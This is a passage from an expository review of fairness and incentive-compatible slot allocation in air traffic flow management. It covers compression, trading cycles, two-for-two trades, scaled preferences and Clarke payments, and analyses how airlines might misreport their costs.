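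The measure also ignores delays that are shorter than expected. A flight with an expected delay of 40 minutes counts the same whether it leaves on time or waits the full 40, so the measure doesn't show when an airline's flights always wait less than expected. It is harder to check as well, because an airline has to reconstruct the queue at every sector on the route to verify an expected delay, whereas anyone can see on a screen that a later flight went first.

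Chin and colleagues compared the two measures in simulations of delivery drones over Toulouse. Four operators flew parcels from warehouses on the edge of the city to random addresses. Each one-kilometre-square sector of airspace had room for one drone, and a minute in the air counted three times as much as a minute on the ground. Dense drone traffic over a city is a harsh test because almost every flight crosses several bottlenecks.

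With 25 flights an hour from each warehouse, the schedule with the lowest delay cost had 0.54 reversals per flight. A small penalty on reversals reduced this to 0.23 without raising the delay cost, much as in the artificial networks. A large penalty left only three reversals in total but raised the delay cost by 19%. Penalising reversals also increased time-order deviation by up to 17%, whereas a small penalty on time-order deviation removed some reversals, though fewer than a direct penalty did.

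Setting the penalty on reversals too high keeps adding delay, because reversals can always reach zero if flights wait long enough. Time-order deviation usually can't reach zero. The program can reduce it only by cutting total delay or by moving delay from flights above their expected delay to flights below it. Once total delay is at its minimum and no flight is below its expected delay, a higher penalty changes nothing. Chin and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer time-order deviation in practice, and it is a good one for an authority that doesn't know the right weight. The average deviation fell only modestly, but its standard deviation across flights fell by 27% at a weight of 2.

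Both measures of fairness got worse as air time became more expensive. When drones can slow down or hover cheaply, the program can delay them just before the congested sector. When they can't, it has to hold them at the warehouse, and the delay puts them out of order in every sector on the route. Lulli and Odoni had found that holding some flights in the air can reduce total delay, and the drone results suggest that it can also make the schedule fairer.

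### Operators that value fairness differently

So far the authority has chosen one measure for everybody, but operators may not agree on it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a logistics company in which one drone brings a parcel to a warehouse and another picks it up. If the second drone arrives before the first, the delivery fails, so the company cares about order. An air taxi firm may care only whether its passengers wait longer than a competitor's.

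Their model lets each operator choose a measure and a weight, and the program minimises total delay cost plus the weighted penalties. In one set of runs, the second of two operators always put a weight of 3 on time-order deviation while the first varied its choice. When the first chose reversals, it suffered fewer of them and the second suffered more. Once the first operator's weight reached about 10, the second's increase exceeded the first's decrease, so the total number of reversals rose. System-wide delay cost and fairness were best when the operators used the same measure with similar weights.

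When both operators cared about time-order deviation and the first had the higher weight, the first had lower deviation and lower delay costs. The second operator's costs rose by more than the first one's fell. An operator can therefore gain by claiming to care more about fairness than it does, and its competitor can do the same. If both double their weights, neither gains an advantage, but the program becomes less efficient. Chin and colleagues leave strategic behaviour to later work. An authority could fix one weight for everybody, but the logistics company would then lose the protection it needs.

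An operator's share of the traffic also matters. In another set of runs, the first operator had a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, and the first operator's share ranged from 20% to 80%. Time-order deviation fell for both when the operator with the lower weight had the larger share. The program can easily accommodate a few flights with high weights, but when most of the traffic has them, the remaining flights absorb the delay. An operator that asks for strict fairness therefore does little harm if it is small, but can shift delay onto its competitors if it is dominant.

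Filing early also brings an advantage. Many drone flights start at short notice, so the simulations also planned traffic in blocks of five or fifteen minutes. Once a drone had its times, later ones had to fit around it, and the penalties applied only among drones in the same block. Shorter blocks raised both delay cost and time-order deviation, and planning one drone at a time raised them most.

### Rerouting, diversion and cost per airline

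Flights can also go around a congested sector. In the six artificial networks, Hamdan and colleagues let the program reroute flights or divert them to another airport, as well as delay or cancel them. Allowing rerouting and diversion reduced total cost by 6.35% on average and cancellations by up to 23.8%.

Rerouting a few flights produced most of this gain. In network 5, the program rerouted 14 of about 3,000 flights, and total delay fell from 1,698 periods to 1,570, a reduction of 32 hours, or more than two hours per detour. The 14 aircraft flew further so that others could leave earlier, which puts them in the same position as T. Neither penalties on order nor time-order deviation compensates their airlines for the extra fuel.

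One remedy is to even out the burden between airlines. Hamdan and colleagues add up everything that the plan costs an airline, including delay, detours, diversions, cancellations and the penalties for overtaking, and divide by its number of flights. They then add to the objective

Π × sum over airlines of |the airline's cost per flight − the average over airlines|

where Π sets how much balance matters. With Π = 1, their index of fairness among the ten airlines improved by 13% on average at no extra cost, presumably because the program again had ties to break. Full balance, with Π = 1,000, produced the increase of 0.2% to 3.0% in network cost that an earlier section reported.

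These prices are low partly because the tests used the same costs for every airline: €1,350 for 15 minutes of delay on the ground, €2,190 for 15 minutes in the air, and €700 for a detour. The program therefore balanced a weighted count of minutes and detours, and airlines did not have to report their costs. If it used each airline's own costs, an airline that claimed twice its true cost per minute would appear to bear far more than the average cost, and the program would move delay from it to its competitors.

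The model also assumes that one central body makes every decision, including which flights to cancel. Hamdan and colleagues compared this with a simulation of current practice, in which the authority assigns delays, each airline reroutes, diverts or cancels its own flights to reduce its costs, and the authority then adjusts the delays, over a series of rounds. Central control lowered the total cost by 1.8% to 7.6% when the airlines' costs did not have to balance. When they did have to balance, it lowered the total by 3% to 6% in four of the networks, and by 16% and 41% in the other two. However, airlines would give up decisions that collaborative decision making leaves to them. For most of these networks, the saving looks small for giving up so much control, particularly as the simulated authority knew every cost exactly.

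### Letting airlines list their routes

Under the FAA's Collaborative Trajectory Options Program, airlines submit the routes they would accept and the authority makes the assignment. The program was still a proposal when Kim and Hansen (2013) analysed it in *A framework for the assessment of collaborative en route resource allocation strategies*. Under an airspace flow program, an airline may accept its flight's later departure time or ask to fly around the constrained area. When traffic managers reroute flights, they typically pick from a standard set of routes without asking the airlines. The new program assigns delays and routes together.

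For each flight, the airline submits several routes and the cost of each, expressed in minutes of ground delay. If it gives a northern detour a cost of 20, it would just as soon wait 20 minutes on the ground for the direct route as fly the detour at once. The authority adds the ground delay that each route currently requires and looks for the lowest sum:

| Route | Cost stated by the airline | Ground delay for the next free slot | Sum |
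|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Northern detour | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Southern detour | 40 | 0 | 40 |

This flight takes the northern detour and leaves 15 minutes late, so the slot at the end of the direct queue stays free for another flight. With only an airspace flow program, the detoured flight would have received a 45-minute delay, and its airline would have had to arrange the detour itself.

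Kim and Hansen model a flight's true cost as

cost = γ × extra minutes in the air + minutes of ground delay + ε

where γ is how many minutes on the ground cost as much as one in the air, and ε covers everything about the route that the authority can't work out for itself. They compare four ways of assigning routes and slots. Two go through the flights one by one, either in the order in which airlines submit their preferences or in schedule order. The other two minimise the total cost over all flights at once, one with complete information about costs, which they consider unrealistic, and the other with partial information.

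In their numerical example, going through the flights in order of submission could produce a lower total cost than the minimisation with partial information. This can happen, for example, when two flights compete for one place on the direct route and the loser has to fly a ten-minute detour. The authority knows that γ is 2 for the first flight and 3 for the second, so it estimates their detour costs at 20 and 30 and gives the direct route to the second. But the detour would also make the first flight's crew run out of duty time, raising its true cost to 60. If the first flight had chosen first, it would have taken the direct route, and the total cost would have been 30.

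The advantage is not guaranteed, because the total would have been 60 again if the second flight had chosen first. The size of ε affects how well the partial optimisation performs. Kim and Hansen assume that ε varies independently from flight to flight, even within one airline, and that the authority knows exactly how long the constraint will last. Both assumptions probably fail in a thunderstorm, when a whole bank of connecting flights may have the same reason to avoid a detour.

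Schedule order produced higher total costs than order of submission but more equitable assignments. Order of submission favours airlines with large operations centres, which could submit their lists within minutes while small operators are still working out their options. It also encourages airlines to submit before they know how the weather will develop, which makes their stated costs less accurate.

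European researchers Dalmau, Melgosa and colleagues (2020) propose a similar framework, in which airlines first plan their preferred trajectories for all their flights and the Network Manager uses these to assess demand. As in the American program, the aim is to lower the cost of a regulation to the airlines.

The incentive to misreport depends on the rule. If flights choose in schedule order, an airline with a single flight can't gain by misstating its route costs, since its report only determines which of the remaining options it receives. An airline with several flights can sometimes gain by understating the cost of a detour for its first flight, which leaves a direct slot for a later one that needs it more. When the authority minimises total cost, even an airline with a single flight can gain by overstating the cost of a detour, just as airline B gained in the six-flight example by exaggerating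 its cost per minute.

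## Exchanging slots without money

Ration-by-schedule assigns some slots to flights that cannot use them. Other slots become vacant later, for example when an airline cancels a flight because the delay would take its crew past their legal working hours. If the airline has no other flight that can arrive in time, the slot goes to waste unless a competitor's flight moves up.

### Compression, step by step

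Since 1998 the FAA has filled these gaps with compression. Ball and colleagues describe the procedure, which starts with a vacant slot:

1. Look for a later flight of the airline that owns the slot. If several could use it, move up the one that comes first in the current schedule.
2. If the owner has no such flight, move up the first flight of any other airline that can use the slot, and give the owner the slot that this flight leaves.
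3. Repeat with the slot that has just become vacant. When no flight can use it, go on to the next vacant slot.

Suppose that airline B cancels B1 after the authority has given out the six slots in the running example. The table compares compression with a simpler rule that moves every flight up in order:

| Slot | Before | After compression | Everyone moves up in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A1 | A1 | A1 |
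| 9:10 | vacant (B) | A2 | A2 |
| 9:20 | A2 | B2 | C1 |
| 9:30 | C1 | C1 | B2 |
| 9:40 | B2 | A3 | A3 |
| 9:50 | A3 | vacant | vacant |

B2 is due at 9:20, so it cannot use the 9:10 slot. A2 takes that slot instead, and airline B gets A2's old slot in return, which lets B2 arrive on time. A3 then moves into B2's old slot, and no flight can use the 9:50 slot.

The remaining flights wait 30 minutes in total under either rule. Compression saves 20 minutes for B2 and none for C1, whereas the simpler rule saves ten for each. Airline B's larger reward under compression is worth €200 to it, while airline C misses a saving of €1,000. C1 is no worse off than before the cancellation, because compression never moves a flight to a later slot.

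The FAA usually runs compression every hour, and sometimes every 15 minutes. Schummer and Vohra cite an estimate that improvements in reallocating slots saved airlines $65 million a year in 1998 and 1999.

An airline may not want to cancel a flight before it knows what it will get in return. A procedure called slot credit substitution lets it offer to give up a slot on condition that another of its flights moves up. Schummer and Vohra consider this unwieldy because it requires a separate process, a second airline must take part at the same time, and neither airline may rearrange its own flights within the slots concerned.

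### What compression gets out of the airlines

Compression depends on airlines reporting the earliest time each flight can land. Schummer and Vohra ask whether an airline could gain by misreporting these times. In their model, an airline is better off only if at least one of its flights moves earlier and none moves later. If one flight moves earlier and another moves later, the model does not rank the two schedules.

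By this standard, compression is strategy-proof for arrival times. To see why, consider the first point at which a false report changes the outcome. The procedure must be checking whether some flight can use a slot *s*. There are two possibilities:

- The airline has falsely said that the flight cannot make *s*. An honest report would have brought the flight to *s* or earlier. It now ends up later than *s*, since compression never puts a flight ahead of its reported time.
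- The airline has falsely said that the flight can make *s*. The flight gets a slot that it cannot reach, and any further move would only take it earlier.

Either way at least one flight loses, so the airline is not better off.

The result is weaker than it looks because airlines may rearrange their flights afterwards. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) gives an example with four slots. Slot 1 is vacant, and its owner has no flights left. Airline A has flights in slots 2 and 4, and delay to the second matters more to it. The flight in slot 2 cannot arrive any earlier, while the one in slot 4 can use any slot. Airline B's flight is in slot 3 and can also use any slot.

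If A is honest, B's flight takes slot 1 and A's expensive flight moves up to slot 3. A then swaps its two flights, so the expensive one lands in slot 2 and the cheap one in slot 3. If A instead falsely claims that its cheap flight can use slot 1, that flight gets the slot, B's flight moves to slot 2 and A's expensive flight again moves up to slot 3. After the swap, the expensive flight lands in slot 1 and the cheap one in slot 3. The false claim therefore gets A's expensive flight in one slot earlier without further delaying its cheap one.

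A could have achieved the same result honestly by swapping its flights before compression ran, because the expensive flight would then have been first in line for slot 1. Schummer and Abizada prove that if every airline has put its own flights in the best order beforehand, no airline can use a false arrival time to help one of its flights without hurting another. An authority that uses compression therefore has reason to remind airlines to rearrange their flights first.

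### A trade that compression misses

Compression assigns an airline its trading partner, and the airline may have preferred another. Schummer and Vohra show this with three airlines, A, B and C, each with one flight. The flights of B and C can use any slot, and A's flight can use any slot from 2 onwards.

| Slot | Owner | Before | After compression | If A and B trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | vacant | C's flight | B's flight |
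| 2 | B | vacant | B's flight | A's flight |
| 3 | C | C's flight | A's flight | C's flight |
| 4 | B | B's flight | vacant | vacant |
| 5 | A | A's flight | vacant | vacant |

Compression starts with slot 1, which A owns but cannot use. C's flight moves up from slot 3 to fill it, and A's flight takes slot 3. B's flight then moves into slot 2, which B owns and which is vacant. But A wants slot 2 and B would rather have slot 1, so a direct swap between them would put both flights one place earlier than compression does.

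The schedule that compression produces is therefore outside the core, the set of schedules that no group of airlines could improve on by trading only the slots its members already hold. Schummer and Vohra use the weak core, in which a group can rule out a schedule only if every member would gain. A stricter version also lets a group rule out a schedule if some members would gain and the others would lose nothing, but this can leave no schedule in the core. Suppose one airline has a vacant slot and no flights, and two others want the slot. Whichever of them goes without could form a group with the owner, who does not care who gets it.

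Both schedules fill slots 1 to 3, so their total delay is the same. Compression divides the gains equally, moving each of the three flights up two places, whereas the swap that produces the core schedule moves A's and B's flights up three places each and leaves C's where it was. The argument for the core schedule is that A and B brought vacant slots to the exchange and C did not.

### The core as a property right

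Economists usually care about the core because a group that could do better alone may leave. For example, a central system for matching doctors to hospitals might collapse if the doctors and hospitals could all gain by making private arrangements. Airlines cannot leave in this way because they cannot run their own landing schedule alongside the FAA's.

Schummer and Vohra base their argument on rights that airlines already have. FAA rules let an airline use its slots for any of its flights, and slot credit substitution lets it trade slots with other airlines. In principle, an airline should therefore end up with at least what it could get by trading. In practice, the substitution process is so cumbersome that many of these trades do not happen. Schummer and Vohra therefore want the reallocation procedure to carry them out directly.

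The argument works only if a right to propose trades amounts to a right to their results. An airline in C's position could reply that it never agreed to this, and that compression also respects ownership, because no airline involuntarily loses a slot it can use. The core gives airlines a stronger property right than Ball and colleagues had in mind when they called slot ownership a main tenet of the system.

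### Trading cycles

Schummer and Vohra propose an alternative to compression called TradeCycle. It adapts a method that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 for people who want to exchange houses. The authority draws arrows between flights and slots:

- from each flight to the earliest remaining slot that it can use;
- from each occupied slot to the flight in it;
- from each vacant slot to its owner's first remaining flight or, if the owner has none left, to the first remaining flight of any airline.

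Every flight and slot has exactly one outgoing arrow, so following the arrows must eventually lead to a loop. Each flight in a loop gets the slot its arrow points to. The authority then removes these flights and slots, redraws the arrows and repeats until every flight has a slot.

In the three-airline example, A's flight points to slot 2. Slot 2 is vacant and belongs to B, so it points to B's flight. B's flight points to slot 1, which is vacant and belongs to A, so slot 1 points back to A's flight. This loop gives slot 2 to A and slot 1 to B. In the next round, C's flight and slot 3 point to each other, so C's flight stays in slot 3. The result is the only core schedule in this example.

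TradeCycle always produces a schedule in the weak core, and by the same standard as for compression, airlines cannot gain by misreporting arrival times. Sometimes it gives the same schedule as compression, as it does in the six-flight example after B1 is cancelled, where C1 still waits 15 minutes.

### Holding on to a useless slot

Neither procedure ensures that airlines release the slots they cannot use. In an example from Schummer and Vohra, airline A owns slots 1 and 3, both vacant, and has one flight that cannot arrive before slot 4. B's first flight cannot arrive before slot 4 either, C's flight can use any slot from 2 onwards, and B's second flight can use any slot. These are the schedules under compression:

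| Slot | Before | A releases slot 1 | A keeps slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vacant (A) | B's second flight | wasted |
| 2 | vacant (B) | C's flight | B's second flight |
| 3 | vacant (A) | vacant | C's flight |
| 4 | C's flight | B's first flight | A's flight |
| 5 | B's first flight | A's flight | B's first flight |
| 6 | A's flight | vacant | vacant |
| 7 | B's second flight | vacant | vacant |

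If A releases slot 1, B's second flight takes it and A gets slot 7, which is useless to A. C's flight then moves into B's slot 2, and B gets the valuable slot 4 in exchange. If A keeps slot 1, B's second flight takes slot 2 instead. C's flight then has to move into A's slot 3, so A gets slot 4. A's flight lands one place earlier than if A had released slot 1, and each of the other three flights lands one place later.

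Holding a slot is technically easy. An airline can delay announcing a cancellation and report that the flight cannot arrive earlier than its present slot, which stops compression from moving the flight. But to judge whether this will benefit it, the airline has to guess which of its competitors' flights can move up and how far. Schummer and Vohra leave to later research how often such opportunities arise in real traffic.

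They give a similar example for TradeCycle and conjecture that no procedure can always reach the core and also remove this incentive.

### Full efficiency always invites manipulation

So far an airline has counted as better off only if none of its flights was worse off. But airlines do delay a small aircraft to get a full one in on time. Schummer and Abizada therefore give every flight a cost for each place it is delayed and assume that an airline wants the lowest total cost. They consider rules that are Pareto efficient and individually rational relative to the present schedule. An airline can manipulate any such rule in three separate ways: by reporting a later arrival time than the true one, by misreporting its delay costs, and by withholding a vacant slot.

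The proof for delay costs needs only two airlines and five flights. Each flight's name gives its airline and present slot:

| Flight | Earliest slot | Cost per place | Present slot | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1 | €100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a2 | 1 | €400 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a3 | 2 | €400 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| a4 | 4 | €300 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| b5 | 4 | €300 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Plan X saves airline A €100 and airline B €200. Plan Y saves A €500 and B €100. Every other schedule either makes an airline worse off than it is now or could be replaced by one that saves both more, so the rule must select X or Y.

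If the rule chooses Y, airline B can claim that b1 costs €200 per place. Y would then appear to cost B €100, which would violate individual rationality. The rule would have to switch to X, doubling B's true saving to €200. If the rule chooses X, airline A can claim that a2 costs only €150 per place. X would then appear to cost A €150, so the rule would have to switch to Y, raising A's true saving from €100 to €500.

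Under both plans, B in effect gets slot 4 from A in exchange for moving b1 back, by one place in X and two in Y. Each airline can misreport its costs to make the plan it dislikes look unacceptable. It can also report a false arrival time to make the schedules its competitor prefers look infeasible.

The proof for vacant slots uses a trade among three airlines, A, B and C. A and B would each gain 1, and C would lose 1. To compensate C, either A or B has to move another flight back into a vacant slot it owns, which reduces its gain by 0.9. If A destroys its vacant slot, only B can compensate C, so A keeps its whole gain of 1 and B is left with 0.1. B can likewise keep its whole gain by destroying its own vacant slot.

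These results help explain why the FAA does not ask airlines for delay costs when it reallocates slots. It could use that information to find trades like plan X and plan Y, but airlines would have reason to misreport their costs, and the rule would then be efficient only for the reported costs.

### Rules that reward cancellation

Schummer and Abizada look for rules that use no more information than the FAA already collects. Delay costs may affect how an airline arranges its flights within its own slots, but not which slots it gets. No flight may wait while a slot it could use goes empty.

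Even under these rules, an airline can gain by misreporting arrival times if it is willing to delay one flight to help another. Suppose that slots 1 and 2 are free and a rule would give slot 1 to airline B and slot 2 to airline C. B has a less important flight that can use either slot and a more important one that cannot arrive before slot 2. If B claims that the less important flight cannot make slot 1 either, C's flight takes slot 1 and B's more important flight can have slot 2. The proof in the paper checks every way a rule could divide the first five slots and shows that some airline can always gain by misreporting.

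The incentive to hold vacant slots, in contrast, can be removed. The rules that achieve this build on deferred acceptance, a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised in 1962 for college admissions. They have a simple form here:

1. Take the slots from the earliest to the latest.
2. Offer each slot first to its owner, then to the other airlines in a fixed order of priority. The first airline with an unplaced flight that can use the slot takes it.
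3. When every flight has a place, let each airline arrange its flights within its own slots.

In the seven-slot example, suppose the order after the owner is A, B, C. If A releases slot 1, B's second flight takes it and C's flight takes slot 2. A's flight gets slot 4, because C no longer needs it and A comes next. If A keeps slot 1, B's second flight lands in slot 2 and C's flight in slot 3, while A's flight still gets slot 4, so A has delayed its competitors without gaining anything.

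Schummer and Abizada prove that this always holds, even if the airline later recovers the hidden slot and uses it for another flight. Cancelling a flight also never hurts any remaining flight of any airline, a guarantee that Compression does not offer. This matters when an airline could still operate a flight but might drop it, because each dropped flight leaves room for others.

As a tradeoff, these rules forgo cost-dependent trades between airlines. In the five-flight example, they leave every flight in its present slot, although either plan would benefit both airlines. The schedules they produce are also not always in the core. In Schummer and Vohra's three-airline example, the rule reproduces the compression schedule if C comes before B in the order for slot 1. It gives the core schedule if B comes before C for slot 1 and A comes before C for slot 2.

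The authority therefore has to set an order of priority, which will matter to the airlines. Schummer and Abizada suggest rotating the order from slot to slot, drawing it at random, or favouring airlines that have suffered more delay in the program. They also prove that no other rule of the same type, in which slots don't depend on reported costs, could make every airline at least as well off in every situation.

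### Trading two slots for two

*2-for-2 Slot Trading in GDPs* (Ball and Vossen, 2003) looks for the trades between airlines that are lost under such rules. It points out that in every trade under compression or slot credit substitution, an airline gives up a slot that is worth nothing to it and gets one it can use. Neither procedure exchanges two pairs of useful slots, even where both airlines would gain.

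Plan X is an exchange of this type. Airline A can offer to delay a4 by at most one place if a2 moves up by at least one. Airline B can offer to delay b1 by at most one place if b5 moves up by at least one. A mediator, such as the FAA, finds that the two offers are compatible and carries them out. Vossen and Ball (2006) call these at-least, at-most offers in *Slot Trading Opportunities in Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*. The airlines do not have to state any costs, and an airline cannot end up worse off if it offers only trades it likes.

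The mediator's task is harder with several airlines than with two, because their offers may work only if all are accepted together, and many offers rule each other out. Vossen and Ball formulate the task as an integer program, which took 13 seconds on average to solve for ground delay programs at Boston.

These trades are most useful when the cost of delay rises in steps. Vossen and Ball (2003), in *Resource Rationing and Exchange Methods in Air Traffic Management*, give typical thresholds. After 15 minutes, a flight no longer counts as on time and bags start to miss their connections. After 25 minutes passengers miss theirs, and after 45 minutes crews do. Cutting one flight's delay from 18 minutes to 12 therefore saves a lot, while raising another's from five minutes to 11 costs very little. Two airlines whose flights hold suitable slots can both gain from a trade, even though total delay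 stays the same.

Vossen and Ball tested the idea on 15 programs at Boston from January to April 2001. In one set of tests, each airline wanted as many flights as possible to be less than 15 minutes late. It offered every trade that would bring a late flight within this limit, and the mediator carried out as many offers as it could. Trading produced a much larger improvement than compression did after airlines had cancelled flights delayed by more than two hours, and it came close to the best a central planner could have done. The benefit fell gradually as airlines became less willing to delay one flight to help another, so they do not have to offer every possible trade for the method to work.

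The trades achieved less when airlines wanted to minimise passenger delay. *Dynamic Slot Exchange Mechanisms in Air Traffic Management* (Ball and Vossen, 2004) attributes this to the small carriers at Boston, most of whose flights have few passengers. A central planner would delay these flights in favour of flights with more passengers, but the small carriers have no reason to agree because they have no large flights of their own to move up in return.

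Airline C would gain far more from swapping C1's slot with A2's than airline A would lose, but C has no other flight with which to make up A's loss. Two-for-two trades cannot help an airline with only one flight in the program, however expensive its delay, but payments or credits could.

### A practical version, and a network version

Airlines cannot write out thousands of offers by hand during a storm. *Dynamic Airline Slot Exchange during Ground Delay Programs* (Vossen, Ball and Montebello, 2004) reduces the work to one new number per flight, the latest time the airline would accept for that flight. High-priority flights may only move earlier, while low-priority flights may move later, up to that time.

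The mediator can then choose the trades that move high-priority flights up the most in total. It can also add a term that shares the benefits among airlines in proportion to the offers they made. Vossen and colleagues tried both versions on 15 programs at 12 US airports. The results depended heavily on how airlines chose their offers, and an airline's best approach depended on its timetable, costs, attitude to risk and competitors' behavior. An airline therefore has to choose its offers strategically, which it doesn't have to do under schedule order.

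A trade between two airlines can also affect airspace beyond the airport involved. If two flights swap landing slots at Boston, both will cross the sectors on the way at different times, when one of those sectors may be full. Bertsimas and Gupta therefore include two-for-two trades in the second stage of their network model, after a first stage that minimises delay and limits reversals. *Integrating Slot Exchange, Safety, Capacity, and Equity Mechanisms Within an Airspace Flow Program* (2011) describes a related model that takes trade offers from several ground delay programs at once. The model chooses among alternative flight plans, accounting for sector workload, conflicts between aircraft and how evenly the accepted trades benefit the airlines.

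### Scaled preferences

In a method Soomer and Franx proposed in 2008, each airline instead tells an authority what a delay to each of its flights would cost. The authority rescales the figures so that every airline has the same average cost per flight, then chooses the schedule with the lowest total scaled cost. The rescaling removes the most obvious reason to exaggerate, because an airline that doubles all its figures ends up with the same scaled costs.

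In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Reallocation Mechanisms for Airport Landing Slots*, Baek and Balakrishnan compare this method with two-for-two trades. They let the authority reject any schedule that an airline reports would leave it worse off. The authority can also limit each airline's net movement, which is the time some of its flights lose minus the time its others gain. Under the strictest limit, an airline must lose exactly as many minutes as it gains.

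Airlines can still misreport the differences between their flights. In one example, airline C has two flights with true costs of 1.1 and 0.9 per place. If C reports these costs, the higher-cost flight moves up one place and the lower-cost flight moves back one, which saves C 0.2. If C reports 1.3 and 0.7, its reported gap is larger than the gap between airline B's flights, so C gets the larger move instead of B. Each of C's flights then moves two places, which saves C 0.4 at its true costs.

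Whether to exaggerate the differences depends on the limit on net movement. Take an airline whose scaled costs are 1.33 and 0.67:

- With the strictest limit, the airline's flights can only move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and every such move with the dearer flight going up is a gain. Exaggeration makes these moves look more valuable, so the airline gets more of them.
- With a loose limit, exaggeration is dangerous. If the airline reports 1.66 and 0.34, the authority may move the dearer flight up one place and the cheaper one back four. This looks like a small gain for the airline, but it is really a loss of 1.35. By making its costs look almost equal, the airline rules out such exchanges and accepts only those that clearly favour it.

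Baek and Balakrishnan simulated both cases on 62 ground delay programs at San Francisco and 36 at LaGuardia in the summer of 2016, with one airline misreporting and the others reporting honestly. Under the strictest limit, the airline's savings kept rising as it exaggerated more. Under the loosest limit, it did best when it reported only a tenth of the true differences.

If all airlines exaggerate by the same factor, the authority chooses the same schedule as if all had been honest, and each airline then has reason to exaggerate further. Baek and Balakrishnan suspect that no equilibrium exists, meaning that whatever the airlines report, at least one would want to change its report. Their argument is exact only under the strictest limit, because under a looser one exaggeration also changes which schedules the authority considers acceptable to an airline.

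### How airlines would choose their trades

A different weakness of two-for-two trades is that an airline may get a poor trade in place of a good one. Suppose airline A wants to move up a valuable flight and can do so by delaying either of two others, for a net gain of 1 or 90. If competitors' offers fit only the trade worth 1, A should offer that trade. If they fit either, A should offer only the trade worth 90, because the mediator counts trades rather than their value and might pick the worse one if A offered both. The best set of offers therefore depends on what the other airlines do, so no strategy is always best, including truthfully offering every acceptable trade.

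Baek and Balakrishnan test two simple strategies that require an airline to look only at its own flights. The airline can offer every trade that would benefit it, or only those that are better than most of the trades they would rule out. The researchers compare the results with the best possible response, which an airline could work out only if it knew every competitor's offers. At San Francisco, an airline that offered only trades above the 80th percentile of their alternatives got 72% of the best possible saving on average. At LaGuardia, an airline using the 75th percentile got 73%.

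When every airline chose the threshold that suited it best, total savings were higher than when all of them offered every profitable trade. Strategic behaviour normally makes a system less efficient, but here it probably helped because the mediator has no information about value and selective offers supply some. If all airlines are very selective, however, few offers fit together and savings collapse. The equilibrium is also only approximate. The calculation did not settle within 24 hours for 16 of the 62 programs at San Francisco and 22 of the 36 at LaGuardia, so Baek and Balakrishnan used its last result.

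Honest scaled preferences saved considerably more than trades in which airlines offered everything profitable. One unit in the table is the cost of delaying an average flight by an hour, and the percentages compare the savings with the total delay in an average program:

| | San Francisco | LaGuardia |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay per program, flight-hours | 30 | 90 |
| Saving from scaled preferences | 4.2 to 4.5 (about 14%) | 8.4 to 9.6 (about 10%) |
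| Saving from two-for-two trades | 1.6 to 1.75 (about 6%) | 3.0 to 3.5 (about 4%) |

The ranges reflect different limits on net movement. For two-for-two trades, even the strictest limit left the number of accepted offers unchanged in more than 93% of programs. The computer's arbitrary choice among equally large sets of trades mattered more, since these sets could differ widely in value. The authority could ask airlines which set they prefer, but that would give them another report to manipulate.

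The comparison probably understates how much trades can help. Baek and Balakrishnan assumed that the cost of a delay rises linearly with its length and roughly in proportion to the number of seats. Vossen and Ball found that the benefits for passengers depended on costs that rise in steps, so that a few minutes can matter a great deal to one flight but hardly affect another.

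## Paying for earlier slots

Airline C has no second flight to trade, but it could pay to move C1 up. In the six-flight example, with each flight acting as its own agent, swapping slots with A2 would save C1 €1,000 and cost A2 €200 without changing the total delay. Any payment from C1 to A2 between those amounts would leave both better off.

Within that range, C1 would like to pay €201 and A2 would like to receive €999, so each has a reason to misstate its cost while they bargain.

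### Selling the slots

A swap assumes that A2 owns the 9:20 slot. The authority could instead keep all the slots and sell them, charging each flight the cost that its presence imposes on the others. This charge is the Clarke payment, named after the economist Edward Clarke:

payment = cost to the others with the flight present − lowest cost to the others without it

The cheapest schedule costs €1,900 and puts C1 in the 9:20 slot. The other five flights then wait a total of 70 minutes, which costs €1,400. Without C1, they would fill the slots from 9:00 to 9:40 and wait a total of 40 minutes, which would cost €800.

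C1's payment = €1,400 − €800 = €600

The €600 is the cost of pushing A2, B2 and A3 back by ten minutes each. The same calculation for every flight gives the payments below. The last column shows what happens if the flights own their schedule-order slots and trade them at the same prices. All amounts are in euros:

| Flight | Schedule order, delay cost | Sale, delay cost | Sale, payment | Sale, total | Trade in own slots, total |
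|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 900 | 100 |
| A2 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 200 |
| C1 | 1,500 | 500 | 600 | 1,100 | 700 |
| B2 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| A3 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 2,700 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 3,900 | 1,900 |

The sale and the trade produce the same schedule, but different parties receive the money. Under the sale, the authority collects €2,000, which is more than the delay costs, and only C1 is better off than under schedule order. B1 pays €800 for the slot it would have had anyway. Under the trade, C1 sells its 9:30 slot for €400 and buys A2's for €600, so A2 receives a net €200, exactly enough to cover its loss.

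The sale removes the reason to exaggerate delay costs. When the authority simply minimised reported cost, airline B gained €400 by claiming that B2's delay cost €200 a minute. With Clarke payments, the same claim saves B2 €400 of delay but raises its payment from €200 to €1,400.

### A market for delay

With hundreds of flights, one set of slot prices is more convenient than a separate calculation for each flight. Vazirani (2018), in *A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*, describes such a market, an idea that dates from 2010. Airlines pay the FAA to "buy away" delay, and for each flight they supply a single number, the cost of one unit of delay. The FAA gives each flight a landing window, meaning the set of slots it may use, and then solves a linear program that minimises

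sum over flights *i* and slots *s* of α_*i* × *d_i*(*s*) × *x*(*i*, *s*)

Here α_*i* is the flight's cost per unit of delay, *d_i*(*s*) is its delay in slot *s*, and *x*(*i*, *s*) is 1 if it gets that slot and 0 otherwise. Every flight must get a slot, and no slot may take more flights than its capacity. Unlike the network models, this program always has an optimal solution in whole numbers, even if fractions are allowed, so it is quick to solve.

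Every linear program has a companion problem, called the dual, which puts a value on each constraint. Here the values on the capacity limits serve as slot prices. They form an equilibrium, which means that two things hold:

- At these prices, no flight could lower the sum of its delay cost and its slot price by choosing another slot.
- A slot with room to spare is free.

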